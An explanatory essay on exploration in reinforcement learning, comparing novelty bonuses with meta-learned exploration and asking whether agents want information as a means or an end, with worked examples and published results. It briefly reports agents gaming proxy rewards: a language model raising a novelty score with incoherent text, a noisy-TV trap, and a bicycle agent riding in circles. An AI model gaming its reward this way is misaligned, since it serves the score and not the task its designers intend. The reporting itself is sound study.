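# Learned exploration and built-in curiosity bonuses: does an artificial agent want information as a means or as an end?

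## Two ways to make an agent explore, and two ways to want something

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts to get higher scores later. It will usually do badly unless it explores, which means sometimes trying things whose results it cannot yet predict. Researchers can get a program to explore in two ways. They can add to its score when it encounters something new, or they can score it only on success at tasks and arrange the training so that programs that explore succeed more often. Either way, the program ends up seeking information, which raises the question of whether it wants that information as a means, as an end, or not at all.

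Suppose two such programs each steer a robot through a room that neither has seen. A shelf by the door holds a token worth 1 point, and a closed cabinet stands at the far end. Both robots pass the shelf, cross the room and open the cabinet. The first program is a bonus agent, which means it was trained with an exploration bonus. Its designer added points for opening anything it had not opened before. The second program is a learned explorer, and its designer added no such points. It trained in hundreds of other rooms, visiting each one several times and scoring only for tokens, and in those rooms an early look in the cabinet tended to bring in more tokens by the end. This method is called meta-reinforcement learning, and it trains one agent with memory on many tasks so that the agent learns how to learn a new task.

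Both kinds exist outside the example. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) trained language models on mathematics problems and added a bonus to the score for a correct answer. The bonus was larger when the model rated its own response as less probable, and it raised results on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, by about 3 points. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave a small language model up to three attempts at each task and no bonus, but credited early attempts for the scores of later ones. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, success rose by 11 percentage points on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on a simulated shopping site. They also describe a navigation problem similar to the room, where an agent sees only part of its surroundings and the best plan is usually to spend the first attempt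 looking around and finding the target, then go straight to it on the second.

### Agent, policy, reward and value

The agent is whatever chooses the actions, and the environment is everything it acts on. Computer scientists call anything a reinforcement learning algorithm controls an "agent", so the term doesn't imply a mind. The philosophical paper *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* argues that such systems meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency, but that doesn't settle whether they want anything.

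A policy is the rule that determines which action an agent takes in a given situation, or how probable each action is. For an agent with memory, the situation includes what it remembers. After each action, the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. Task reward is the part given for the task itself, such as the points for tokens.

What training pushes up is the return, the total reward from now on. Researchers usually discount it, so that later rewards count for less:

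$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the next reward and $\gamma$ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. Only the next reward counts when $\gamma$ is 0, while at 0.9 a reward three steps ahead counts 81% as much as the same reward one step ahead.

The value of a situation is the return an agent can expect from it, given its policy. Reward and value often differ. Haas gives the example of making coffee in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers. Grinding the beans is almost certainly not rewarding, but it has high value because it leads to drinking the coffee, which is.

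Agents seldom know true values, so they have to estimate them. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) explains one common method using a mouse that hears a sound and then finds cheese, which has a value of 1. If the mouse expected nothing after the sound, the outcome is 1 higher than its estimate, so it raises the value it assigns to the sound. The next time, the sound alone predicts something good, even though it provides no food itself. Many reinforcement learning programs revise their estimates in the same way after each unexpected outcome.

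### When a look in the cabinet pays

An agent exploits when it takes the action that looks best given its current estimates, and explores when it takes some other action and learns from what happens. The two conflict because one action often cannot do both.

Suppose the agent has time on each visit for the shelf or the cabinet, but not both. The shelf always yields 1 point. In one room out of ten the cabinet yields 5 points on every visit, and in the other nine it is always empty. A first look in the cabinet therefore yields 0.5 points on average, half a point less than the shelf. But an agent that finds a full cabinet can go back to it on every later visit and collect 4 points more than the shelf offers. Averaged over all rooms, that adds 0.4 points for each visit still to come.

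With a single visit, looking is only a loss. With two visits, the agent loses 0.5 by looking and gains 0.4 later, which is still a net loss. With three, it gains 0.8 and should look. This 0.8 is the value of information, which is how much better the agent can expect to do later because of what it finds out now. Discounting reduces this value. If each later visit counts for $\gamma$ times the one before, looking is worthwhile over three visits only when $0.4(\gamma + \gamma^2)$ exceeds 0.5, which requires a $\gamma$ above roughly 0.72.

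Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*, claim that agents gain from exploring only because similar situations recur, and that without another try the greedy policy is best. Memory matters too, since a robot that forgot the cabinet between visits would give up its half point for nothing. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained agents purely to maximise reward and found that they still explored. The agents stopped exploring when the researchers removed either the recurring structure of the environment or the agents' memory.

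An exploration bonus of 0.6 points for opening something new raises the cabinet's average value from 0.5 to 1.1, above the shelf's 1, even on a visit that will never be repeated. A well-trained bonus agent will therefore open the cabinet, while an equally well-trained learned explorer that can tell this is its only visit will take the token from the shelf.

### Final, instrumental and realizer desires

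Philosophers sort wants by what they are for. In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to keep his health. Asked why he wants health, he says that sickness is painful. Asked why he hates pain, he has no further reason to give. He might also say that he needs health to work, that he works to get money, and that he wants money for pleasure. But Hume insists that the reasons must stop somewhere, because one thing cannot always be the reason for wanting another.

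In this example, the man's desires for exercise and health are instrumental, because he wants them only as means to something else. His desire to avoid pain is final, because he wants to avoid it at least partly for its own sake. (Philosophers often use "intrinsic" instead of "final".) Hume's argument shows that a creature whose desires form a chain like this must want something for its own sake, but not what that something is. Some creatures could want to find things out for its own sake, just as others want to avoid pain.

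The words "at least partly" matter because someone can want a thing both for its own sake and for its effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes a father who wants his child to do well for the child's own sake and also because he would otherwise lose sleep. So a proof that information helps an agent does not show that the agent wants it only as a means.

A further kind of desire, easily mistaken for an instrumental one, is what the encyclopedia calls a realizer desire: wanting something because it would count as an instance of what one finally wants. Suppose someone is woken by a drunk shouting in the street, feels the urge to yell back, and wants not to act on it. Keeping quiet is a means if the worry is a rock through the window, but if the person simply wants to be a civil and tolerant neighbour, keeping quiet is already a piece of civil behaviour. Schmidtz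 (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, works with a closely related notion, the constitutive end, and notes that people can justify such ends by pointing to the further end, which they can't do for the final end where the chain stops. In the room, an agent with a final desire to know its surroundings would want to see inside this particular cabinet as a realizer of that desire, though to an observer it would look just like an agent hunting for tokens.

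The two vocabularies could be matched by taking reward to mark what an agent wants as an end, and value without reward to mark what it wants as a means. Haas defends a roughly similar theory that covers both kinds of desire, in which to desire something is to attribute reward or expected value to it, below the level of conscious thought. Applying this theory to the two robots goes beyond what Haas proposes, but it would imply that the bonus agent wants novelty for its own sake, while the learned explorer wants tokens and opens cabinets to get them.

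That may be right, but it needs more argument. In the standard theory, as de Font-Reaulx points out, reward both teaches the agent and is what the agent aims at, and in animals these two roles may well be separate. De Font-Reaulx proposes that an animal's reward signals are only evidence about some more basic quantity that its mind tries to maximise. If the roles can also be separate in a machine, rewarding a robot for novelty explains how it came to open cabinets but not what it is aiming at when it opens them.

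Novelty also differs from information. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) treats the definition of novelty for a language model as an open question, and warns that a model can raise its score on some easily computed measures by producing incoherent text. An agent trained on such a measure might have a final desire for something, but it would hardly be a desire for knowledge.

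### Derived in origin, derived in role

An appetite is derived if it rests on another want, and basic if it does not. But "rests on" has two meanings, and most of the dispute over the learned explorer depends on which is meant. A want is derived in origin if it arose from another want, and derived in role if it still depends on that other want and would disappear without it.

*The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (Allport, 1937) describes a student who takes up a subject because the college requires it, to please his parents, or because the class meets at a convenient hour. Years later he is absorbed in it, perhaps for life, and unhappy without it, though the requirement has lapsed and his parents' opinion no longer matters to him. His want is derived in origin, because he first studied for the sake of something else, but no longer in role, because he now studies for the subject's own sake.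 A classmate who stops studying once the exam is over has a want that is derived in both senses. Allport thought adult motives were generally like the absorbed student's, and that their tie to their origins was "historical, not functional".

Perhaps the student now studies because he enjoys it, so that enjoyment has replaced his original reason. A psychological hedonist, who holds that people want only pleasure for its own sake, would say the same about every case on Allport's list. Some of Allport's evidence may also reflect habit. He includes rats that kept taking a long path for a time after learning a shorter one, and a routine that lasts for a while is weaker evidence of an end than a lifetime's devotion. If a want persists after its original reason has gone, that is evidence against its being derived in role from that reason, but it does not show that the want has become final.

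The learned explorer clearly came to search because searching raised task reward during training, though whether it ever wanted task reward is a separate question. It is harder to tell whether it now seeks information as a means or as an end. Removing the reward to see what happens is an awkward test for a machine, because once training is over and the network no longer changes, its habits may persist without the reward in either case.

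The designer of a bonus agent typically wants novelty only as a means to better task performance. Dai and colleagues, for example, cap their bonus relative to the task reward and typically shrink its weight during training, so that it does not dominate the task reward. The agent receives the bonus without the designers' reasoning, so novelty could be an end for the agent even though it is a means for them.

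### Four answers

On one view, the learned explorer wants information only as a means to doing well at its tasks. On another, training has made it want information for its own sake, much as the student came to want his subject. A third view is that the answer depends on the timescale, since what is true of the whole course of training need not be true of the trained agent's few minutes in one room. Some deny that either robot wants anything, in which case neither wants information as a means or as an end.

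## How an exploration bonus works and what it does to the agent's goal

Suppose $r_t$ is the task reward at step $t$, and $b_t$ measures how new or surprising the agent's latest experience was. A bonus agent trains on the sum

$$r_t^{\text{total}} = r_t + \beta\, b_t$$

The designer chooses $\beta$ (beta), which sets the weight of the novelty bonus relative to task reward. With $\beta$ at 0, only task reward is left. *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) points out that researchers typically train agents on the sum of the two but measure performance on task reward alone. Training therefore rewards the agent for novelty that doesn't count in the final evaluation.

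### From the bonus to the value estimates

When a learner revises its value estimates after an unexpected outcome, the error it corrects now includes the bonus:

$$\delta = r + \beta b + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where $V(s)$ is the estimated value of the situation the agent has just left and $V(s')$ that of the one it has entered. The learner then moves $V(s)$ some fraction of the way towards the better figure.

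Early in training, the bonus agent from the room with the cabinet stands in front of the unopened cabinet and expects no reward. It opens the cabinet and finds it empty, but opening it earns a bonus of 0.6, so $\delta$ is 0.6. If the agent corrects half of each error, it now values standing in front of an unopened cabinet at 0.3. In the next new room, stepping from the middle of the floor to the cabinet takes it from a situation worth 0 to one worth 0.3. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, $\delta$ for that step is 0.27, so the middle of the floor gains value too. After enough rooms, the value spreads back to the door.

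If we replaced the bonus with a token worth 0.6 in each cabinet, every number in the calculation would stay the same. The update has no term for where the 0.6 came from, so novelty reinforces the walk across the room exactly as a token would.

Some programs estimate future task reward and future bonuses separately. The agent in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) did this and then added the two estimates. Keeping them separate let the researchers discount the two at different rates, and count future bonuses past a "game over" while counting task reward only up to it. But the agent still learned from the sum, so expected bonuses could outweigh expected task reward.

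The two rewards do differ over time. A token gives the same reward whenever the agent finds one, but the bonus for an experience usually shrinks as the agent repeats it, so the agent is learning to pursue a reward that its own exploration reduces.

### Three ways to measure novelty

The oldest family of bonuses counts visits. If $N(s)$ is the number of times the agent has been in situation $s$, a common choice is

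$$b = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

so that, before multiplying by $\beta$, the first visit pays 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. Counting works when someone can list the situations. In a video game almost no screen ever recurs exactly, so every count stays near one and everything looks new. Researchers get around this by estimating how many similar screens the agent has seen.

A second family pays for failed predictions. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), one network turns each screen into a short list of numbers, $\phi(s)$, and another tries to predict the next list from the current one and the agent's action. The bonus is proportional to the error:

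$$b_t \propto \lVert \hat{\phi}(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

where the hat marks the prediction. The first network learns its numbers by working out, from two successive screens, which action the agent took between them. Clouds drifting in the background don't help with that, so the network has little reason to encode them.

A bonus based on prediction error has a well-known weakness called the "noisy TV" problem. An agent rewarded for failing to predict what comes next can keep earning that reward forever by watching random static on a screen. Burda and colleagues saw a version of this in a real game, where their setup sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random. An agent with a prediction bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because at the boundary it could never predict which room the next step would leave it in.

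Their own method, random network distillation, replaces the question the agent has to answer. They take a network $f$ with random weights, never train it, and train a second network $\hat{f}$ to imitate its output on every screen $x$ the agent sees:

$$b = \lVert \hat{f}(x) - f(x) \rVert^2$$

Imitation is good on familiar kinds of screen and poor on unfamiliar ones, so the error works as a measure of novelty. Since $f$ always gives the same output for the same screen, a coin toss no longer keeps the error high. This only partly solves the problem. *Never Give Up*, by Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, tested an agent with this bonus in mazes whose walls changed colour at random on every step, and the agent failed to explore them. It learned to avoid the walls, because touching one ended the episode, but beyond that it only had to stay alive to keep seeing new colour patterns.

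### Montezuma's Revenge

Burda and colleagues tested distillation on six Atari games in which points are rare. The best known is *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to collect keys and get past traps, and rewards can lie hundreds of steps apart even under perfect play. These were the average final scores:

| Game | With distillation bonus | Without bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
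| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 6,464 |

In 2018, this became the first method to beat the average human on *Montezuma's Revenge* without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. In one longer run, the agent visited all 24 rooms of the first level and scored 17,500. The bonus did not improve the agent's score on *Solaris* or *Pitfall!*.

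The researchers also trained agents on the bonus alone. These agents still found more than half the rooms, and in the best setting four runs out of five reached a top score of 6,700. They picked up keys because keys open doors and new rooms lie behind doors. If reward marks what an agent wants as an end, these agents wanted keys as a means to novelty, the reverse of how the learned explorer is usually described. An observer who saw only the scores could easily have thought the agents were after points.

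Agents with both rewards often did what Burda and colleagues call "dancing with skulls". Once an agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often went on jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. The researchers suggest that these moments stay rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach, so the agent keeps getting a bonus for them. With little left to gain in score, the agent was taking these risks for novelty.

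### Agents with several bonus weights

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues wanted a bonus that would not run out. In *Never Give Up*, the agent keeps a memory of the current episode and gets a larger bonus for situations unlike anything in it. Each episode starts with an empty memory, so the agent can earn the bonus again in familiar places. A slower distillation bonus multiplies this episodic bonus by up to five for situations that are new across all of training.

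A bonus that never vanishes always partly drives the policy, and the researchers note that it "cannot be easily turned off" because it is built into the value estimates. They therefore trained 32 policies in one network, each with its own $\beta$ between 0 and 0.3. The network receives $\beta$ as an input, and setting it to 0 gives a policy that aims only at task reward. The agent averaged 8,400 points on *Pitfall!*, where no earlier method had scored above zero without demonstrations or hand-crafted features. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the most exploratory policy scored higher than the one trained only for task reward.

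*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot et al., 2020) added a controller that picks one of the 32 policies at the start of each episode and learns which to pick from the task score alone. With this and other changes, the agent beat the human benchmark on all 57 games of the standard Atari set. In several games the controller began with exploratory policies and later moved to ones that gave novelty less weight. Novelty therefore counted as reward for the individual policies, but the controller learned to pick novelty-seeking policies only as far as they raised the score.

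They also built a small test in which the two aims conflict. An agent and a coin start at random places in an empty room of 15 by 15 squares. Stepping on the coin earns 1 point and ends the episode. To maximize task reward, the agent should walk straight to the coin. With a large enough bonus, it does best by avoiding the coin and visiting every other square, which earns no task reward. If the coin didn't end the episode, the agent could pick it up first and then explore, and the aims would no longer conflict.

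### When a bonus changes the best policy

Whether extra reward changes what an agent should do has an exact answer for one class of rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied reward shaping, the practice of adding reward to guide a learner. Let the designer give every situation a score $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, such as its closeness to the goal. The theorem concerns extra rewards of the form

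$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Adding such a reward leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever $\Phi$ is. To see why, add up the extra reward along a path through situations $s_0, s_1, s_2$ and so on, discounting as usual:

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big) + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. What remains depends only on where the agent started, which it can no longer affect. The extra reward therefore shifts the return of every option by the same amount. (In a task that stops after a fixed time, the designer must also set the final potential to zero.)

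Without this cancellation, an agent can learn the wrong behaviour. In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) recall a simulated bicycle rider that was rewarded for moving towards a goal but not penalised for moving away. It learned to ride in small circles. If the reward had been based on a potential, the rider would have lost as much by moving away from the goal as it had gained by moving towards it.

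Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other added reward may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows something more about the environment. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is harmless too.)

Two later results show how little a potential-based reward changes. Müller and Kudenko (2025) note that it preserves the ranking of all policies by return, including which one is best. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner given this reward makes the same updates as one that instead starts with the potential added to its value estimates. The potential is therefore more like an initial guess about where reward will be found than an additional goal.

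Most exploration bonuses don't have this form. They depend on the agent's whole history, and no later penalty cancels them when the novelty wears off. The survey *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says that they may change the best policy, but that in practice they often help agents find better policies. The 0.6 bonus for opening the cabinet changes the best policy on a last visit to the room.

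The theorem is about policies, not desires, but it suggests one precise sense in which an added reward gives an agent a new end: an agent maximising total reward would sometimes give up task reward to get it. By this standard, potential-based shaping never adds an end, but the bonus in the room does.

The standard misses some cases. A bonus of 0.3 would raise the cabinet's average value on a last visit from 0.5 to 0.8, still below the shelf's 1. The best policy would stay the same, but novelty would affect the value estimates just as before. People can also want something for its own sake and always want something else more. A potential is different because, however large it is, it can't change which policy is best in any environment.

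Bonuses that fade during training raise another difficulty for the standard. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method that steadily lowers the weight of the added reward to zero before training ends. By that standard, novelty is an end for the agent early in training but not when training finishes, although the agent may have changed little in between.

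The theorem is least helpful for a frozen agent, the kind people use. Once training stops, the designer can switch the bonus off, and no reward changes the weights. Judged by the rewards it still receives, the agent has no added end. But a network trained with the 0.6 bonus and then frozen will keep opening cabinets on last visits. The theorem compares the best policies for two reward functions, and a trained network may keep following a policy suited to a reward it no longer receives.

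Researchers have also tried to keep the bonus while removing its effect on the best policy. In a 2024 paper, Forbes and colleagues let the agent collect bonuses throughout an episode and subtracted them all at the last step. This worked in small grid worlds, but their 2025 paper reports that on *Montezuma's Revenge* neither this method nor the fading one could outperform plain distillation. Their replacement, which did outperform it, keeps separate estimates of task reward and bonus, and adjusts the bonus only when it would change which action looks best. This showed that a bonus can leave the best policy unchanged without having the potential form. The result is consistent with the 1999 converse because the method uses estimates of the particular environment. An agent trained this way could collect novelty rewards indefinitely and, if its estimates were right, would never have reason to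 give up any task reward for them.

### A bonus in place of the value of information

The bonus described so far is a rough way to encourage exploration. Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, derived a bonus from the value of information.

An ideal agent that doesn't know how its environment works assigns a probability to each way it might work and updates these beliefs after every step. When it plans, it considers how an action will change its beliefs as well as its surroundings. Better beliefs usually lead to more reward later, so it explores only as much as helps it earn reward, without any bonus. However, the number of possible belief states grows so fast that nobody can calculate the ideal plan except in very simple problems.

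Kolter and Ng's algorithm takes a shortcut. It plans as though its beliefs will never change, which makes the calculation easy but leaves out any benefit from learning. To make up for this, it adds a bonus to every action:

$$b = \frac{\beta}{1 + \alpha_0(s,a)}$$

Here $\alpha_0(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent has tried action $a$ in situation $s$, plus some imaginary tries that represent its initial beliefs. The central step of the proof shows that when $\beta = 2H^2$, where $H$ is the number of steps the agent plans ahead, the bonus is at least as large as any extra reward the ideal agent could gain by updating its beliefs. The algorithm is therefore always optimistic about actions it hasn't tried, and becomes less optimistic as it tries them. With high probability, it does nearly as well as the ideal agent on all but a limited number of steps.

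This bonus shrinks faster than the usual one. After 99 tries, $1/(1+n)$ is 0.01, while $1/\sqrt{n}$ is about 0.1. Kolter and Ng proved that an agent with any bonus shrinking faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$ may settle on a slightly worse option and never discover its mistake. They don't count this as a fault, because the ideal agent can do the same. It has no reason to keep checking when that would lose more reward than the answer could gain within its horizon.

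The bonus is an easily computed substitute for the value of information, but it can differ from that value. In the room, looking in the cabinet is worth 0.8 in later gains with three visits ahead and nothing on the last visit. Once the designer has fixed $\beta$, the bonus depends only on how often the agent has looked before, so it is the same in both cases. It can also be far too large. In a test with five situations and a horizon of six steps, the proof required a $\beta$ of 72, while the best value Kolter and Ng found was 2.5.

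The designer treats exploration as a means, but the algorithm's planning doesn't include that reasoning because it assumes that nothing it observes will change its beliefs. In the plan, trying something new earns reward in itself, so if reward marks an end, exploration has become an end for the agent. The ideal agent, by contrast, explores for the sake of later reward and would stop as soon as exploring could no longer increase it.

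### Curiosity bonuses for language models

A language model learning mathematics by reinforcement typically produces several answers to a problem and earns reward for correct ones. It tends to settle early on a few familiar lines of reasoning. Dai and colleagues added a curiosity bonus to counter this, and first tried basing it on how many answers fell into each of a set of cells. They sorted the model's answers into these cells by content and planned to give more reward for rarely visited ones, but most answers fell into the same cell or neighbouring ones.

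They then used the model's own surprise at what it had written. For an answer of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words), $o_1$ to $o_T$, to a question $q$, the bonus is

$$B = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(o_t \mid o_{<t}, q)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gave each token after the ones before it. The total reward is

$$\tilde{r} = r + \omega \min\!\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\ \alpha B\right)$$

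where $\omega$ is a weight that can change during training, $\alpha$ scales the surprise, and $\kappa$ caps the bonus at a fraction of the task reward. The cap prevents the bonus from turning a penalty into a gain, so a wrong answer can't become profitable by being strange. Among correct answers the unusual ones gain most, and among wrong answers the confident ones lose most. In principle a model could still come out ahead by giving up a little accuracy for more surprise, so the cap limits the conflict between the two rewards without removing it.

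The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems. Its average score was 48.2 both without the bonus and with a bonus of constant weight. Lowering the weight in a straight line during training gave 48.7, and lowering it along a smoother curve gave 49.7. The best schedule, which gave 50.6, kept the weight high early on and then removed the bonus abruptly, so the model finished training on task reward alone. By the best-policy standard, it had no added end by then, even though the earlier bonus had helped shape it.

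Dai and colleagues also tried a bonus based on disagreement. They trained sixteen copies of the part that predicts reward on different samples of the model's answers, and gave the model a larger bonus where the copies' predictions differed more. The average score was 48.6 with the bonus and 46.5 with the same training method without it. They proved that, in a simplified setting, this disagreement estimates a count-based bonus, so the method adapts the oldest idea in the field to language.

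Other work measures novelty from the network's internal activity. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) rewards diversity in the model's internal representations of its answers. It leaves open how to reward exploration on tasks where no program can check the answer, without encouraging the model to game the score. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) includes an optional adaptation of the method for such tasks. It averages the activity of the network's final layer over each answer, then compares these averages across a batch of answers to the same prompt. An answer earns more if its average points in a direction that few of the others share. The method rescales the bonus to centre on zero and adds it to the reward with a weight of 0.1, so answers that resemble the rest lose a little reward regardless of their quality.

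## How an agent trained on task reward alone learns to explore

To train an agent that learns to explore, designers leave the task reward unchanged and change the training. The network keeps its memory from one attempt at a task to the next, and it is trained on the total reward from all the attempts. Two groups published this method in November 2016. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues) presented it as a slow learning algorithm that produces a fast one, and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues) called it deep meta-reinforcement learning.

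### The training loop

A trial is one attempt at a task. A block is a run of trials at the same task, during which the agent keeps its memory. (Duan and colleagues call a block a "trial", while Wang and colleagues call it an "episode".) Training in RL² repeats four steps:

1. Draw a task at random from a large family, such as a maze with a new layout and a target in a new place, and clear the network's memory.
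2. Let the network attempt the task for a set number of trials. At each step it receives what it can see, its own last action, the reward that followed, and a signal that shows whether a trial has just ended. Its memory carries over from trial to trial.
3. Add up the reward over the whole block.
4. After many such blocks, adjust the weights so that the total will be higher on average.

The network is recurrent, meaning it carries a memory, stored as a list of numbers, from each step to the next and updates it along the way. The weights, which determine how it updates the memory and which actions it chooses, stay fixed throughout a block. The method therefore has an outer loop, in which an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm slowly changes the weights over thousands of blocks, and an inner loop, in which the network adapts to a single task by changing only its memory.

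When training ends, the outer loop stops but the inner loop continues. Wang and colleagues froze the weights of their networks and tested them on new tasks. In one test, each block of trials used two new pictures, and choosing the correct one always earned a reward. From the second trial on, the best networks chose the rewarded picture every time, whichever one they had tried first.

In a frozen agent, reward is only an input that gives the network evidence about how its last action turned out. Without that input, networks in the bandit tests did no better than chance.

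In a bandit problem, an agent has a limited number of pulls on several slot-machine arms, each of which pays 1 with its own fixed probability, unknown to the agent. With 5 arms and 10 pulls, Duan and colleagues' network collected 6.7 on average, compared with 5.0 for random pulling and 6.6 for the Gittins index, a near-ideal method designed for such problems. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network collected 438.9, less than the Gittins index's 463.7. When Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to copy the Gittins method's choices, it did as well as that method, so the network could evidently carry out a better strategy than the outer loop had found.

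Duan and colleagues also compared the network with Kolter and Ng's bonus algorithm in small random worlds. With 10 trials in each world, the network scored higher, 156.2 to 150.2. With 100 trials, it scored slightly lower, 1,913.7 to 1,935.1. They think the network did well with fewer trials because it had learned to start exploiting sooner when there was too little time to learn how the whole world worked.

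In a maze shown from a first-person view, the network took an average of 52.4 steps to find the target in the first trial and 39.1 in the second. Occasionally it forgot where the target was and searched again.

### Why an early look gets credit

*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field, describes the need to explore as implicit in the aim of maximising reward over a whole block. The update rule shows how this works. In its simplest form, the outer loop changes the weights in the direction

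$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\; G_t\Big]$$

Here $h_t$ is everything the agent has seen and done so far in the block, $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability it gave the action it took, and $G_t$ is the reward from that step to the end of the block. The rule makes each action more probable in proportion to the reward that follows it. In practice, programs first subtract an estimate of the expected reward from $G_t$, so an action becomes less probable if less reward than expected follows it.

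What matters for exploration is that $G_t$ does not stop at the end of a trial. If a robot looks in the cabinet on its first visit and collects tokens from it on the next four, the look gets credit for all those tokens. If $G_t$ covered only the current visit, the look would get credit only for what it brought in that day. (Credit across trials is not always necessary, since Rentschler and Roberts found that some exploration survived without it in a bandit task.)

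Wang and colleagues built a bandit task in which the agent has to give up immediate reward to get information. One of ten arms yields 5 and the other nine yield 1, and the best arm changes from block to block. An eleventh arm yields between 0.1 and 1, and the exact amount shows which of the ten is best. The agent has five pulls per block. On the first pull, the eleventh arm yields 0.55 on average and any other arm 1.4. But an agent that starts with the eleventh arm can then pull the best arm four times, for an average total of 20.55. An agent that tries the ten arms one by one until it finds the best averages only 11. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm once and then went straight to the best one.

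Wang and colleagues added one term to the training objective that favoured spreading probability over many actions, which kept the network from settling on a strategy too early. Unlike an exploration bonus, this term encouraged randomness in familiar and unfamiliar situations alike. It gave no special credit for pulling the informative arm, and in the bandit experiments the researchers reduced its weight to zero by the end of training.

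### Uncertainty as part of the situation

Like Kolter and Ng's bonus, this training approximates the ideal agent that accounts for changes in its own beliefs when it plans. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) describes the problem this agent solves, called the Bayes-adaptive problem. The agent treats its belief about the environment as part of its situation, so standing at a closed cabinet without knowing what is inside is a different situation from standing there knowing it is full.

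The best policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t R^+_t\right]$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in the whole block and $R^+_t$ is the task reward that the agent expects at step $t$, given its belief. The value of being in situation $s$ with belief $b$ is then

$$V(s, b) = \max_a\, \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma V(s', b')\,\big]$$

Neither formula has a separate term for information. Information matters only because an action changes $b$ as well as $s$, and the agent can expect more reward with some beliefs than with others.

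Zintgraf and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid where a goal lies in one of many possible squares. The ideal agent searches the squares systematically in the first trial, then walks straight to the goal from the second trial on. With posterior sampling, a common shortcut, the agent guesses where the goal is, walks there, and guesses again if it was wrong. This agent wastes time revisiting squares, and it took six trials to match the ideal agent. VariBAD, which trains one part of the network to infer what kind of task it is in and another to act on that inference, matched the ideal agent from the third trial.

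According to *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), a trained network approximates the ideal policy if it is expressive enough and training finds the best possible weights. Training often doesn't find them. The ideal policy also requires some record of what the agent believes, and *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (Alver and Precup, 2021) reports evidence that the network's memory acts as this record.

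### Two boxes

Suppose Box A gives a reward of 0.6 every time the agent opens it. Box B gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, with equal probability, and the agent can find out which only by opening it. The agent has $T$ choices left, and later rewards count as much as immediate ones.

The boxes themselves never change, so all that can change is the agent's belief. At first it gives B a 50% chance of being the good kind, and a single look turns this into certainty one way or the other. If B is good, each later choice is worth 1. If B is empty, the agent goes back to A and each later choice is worth 0.6. The average is 0.8. Opening B first and then choosing the better box therefore brings in $0.5 + 0.8(T-1)$, while always opening A brings in $0.6T$. The difference is

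$$0.5 + 0.8(T-1) - 0.6T = 0.2T - 0.3$$

| Choices left | Open B first | Always open A | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.2 | +0.1 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 6.0 | +1.7 |

Opening B lowers the expected reward on that choice by 0.1, but the information raises the expected reward on each later choice by 0.2. If A gave a reward of 1 instead of 0.6, nothing the agent could find in B would improve its later choices, so the ideal agent would never open B, however much time it had.

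A bonus agent gets an extra 0.2 for opening an untried box. If it has already tried A and has one choice left, it values B at 0.7 (0.5 of expected task reward plus the bonus) and A at 0.6. It opens B, giving up 0.1 of expected task reward for information it cannot use. With two or more choices left, the bonus agent and the ideal agent both open B. An observer could therefore tell them apart only on the last choice.

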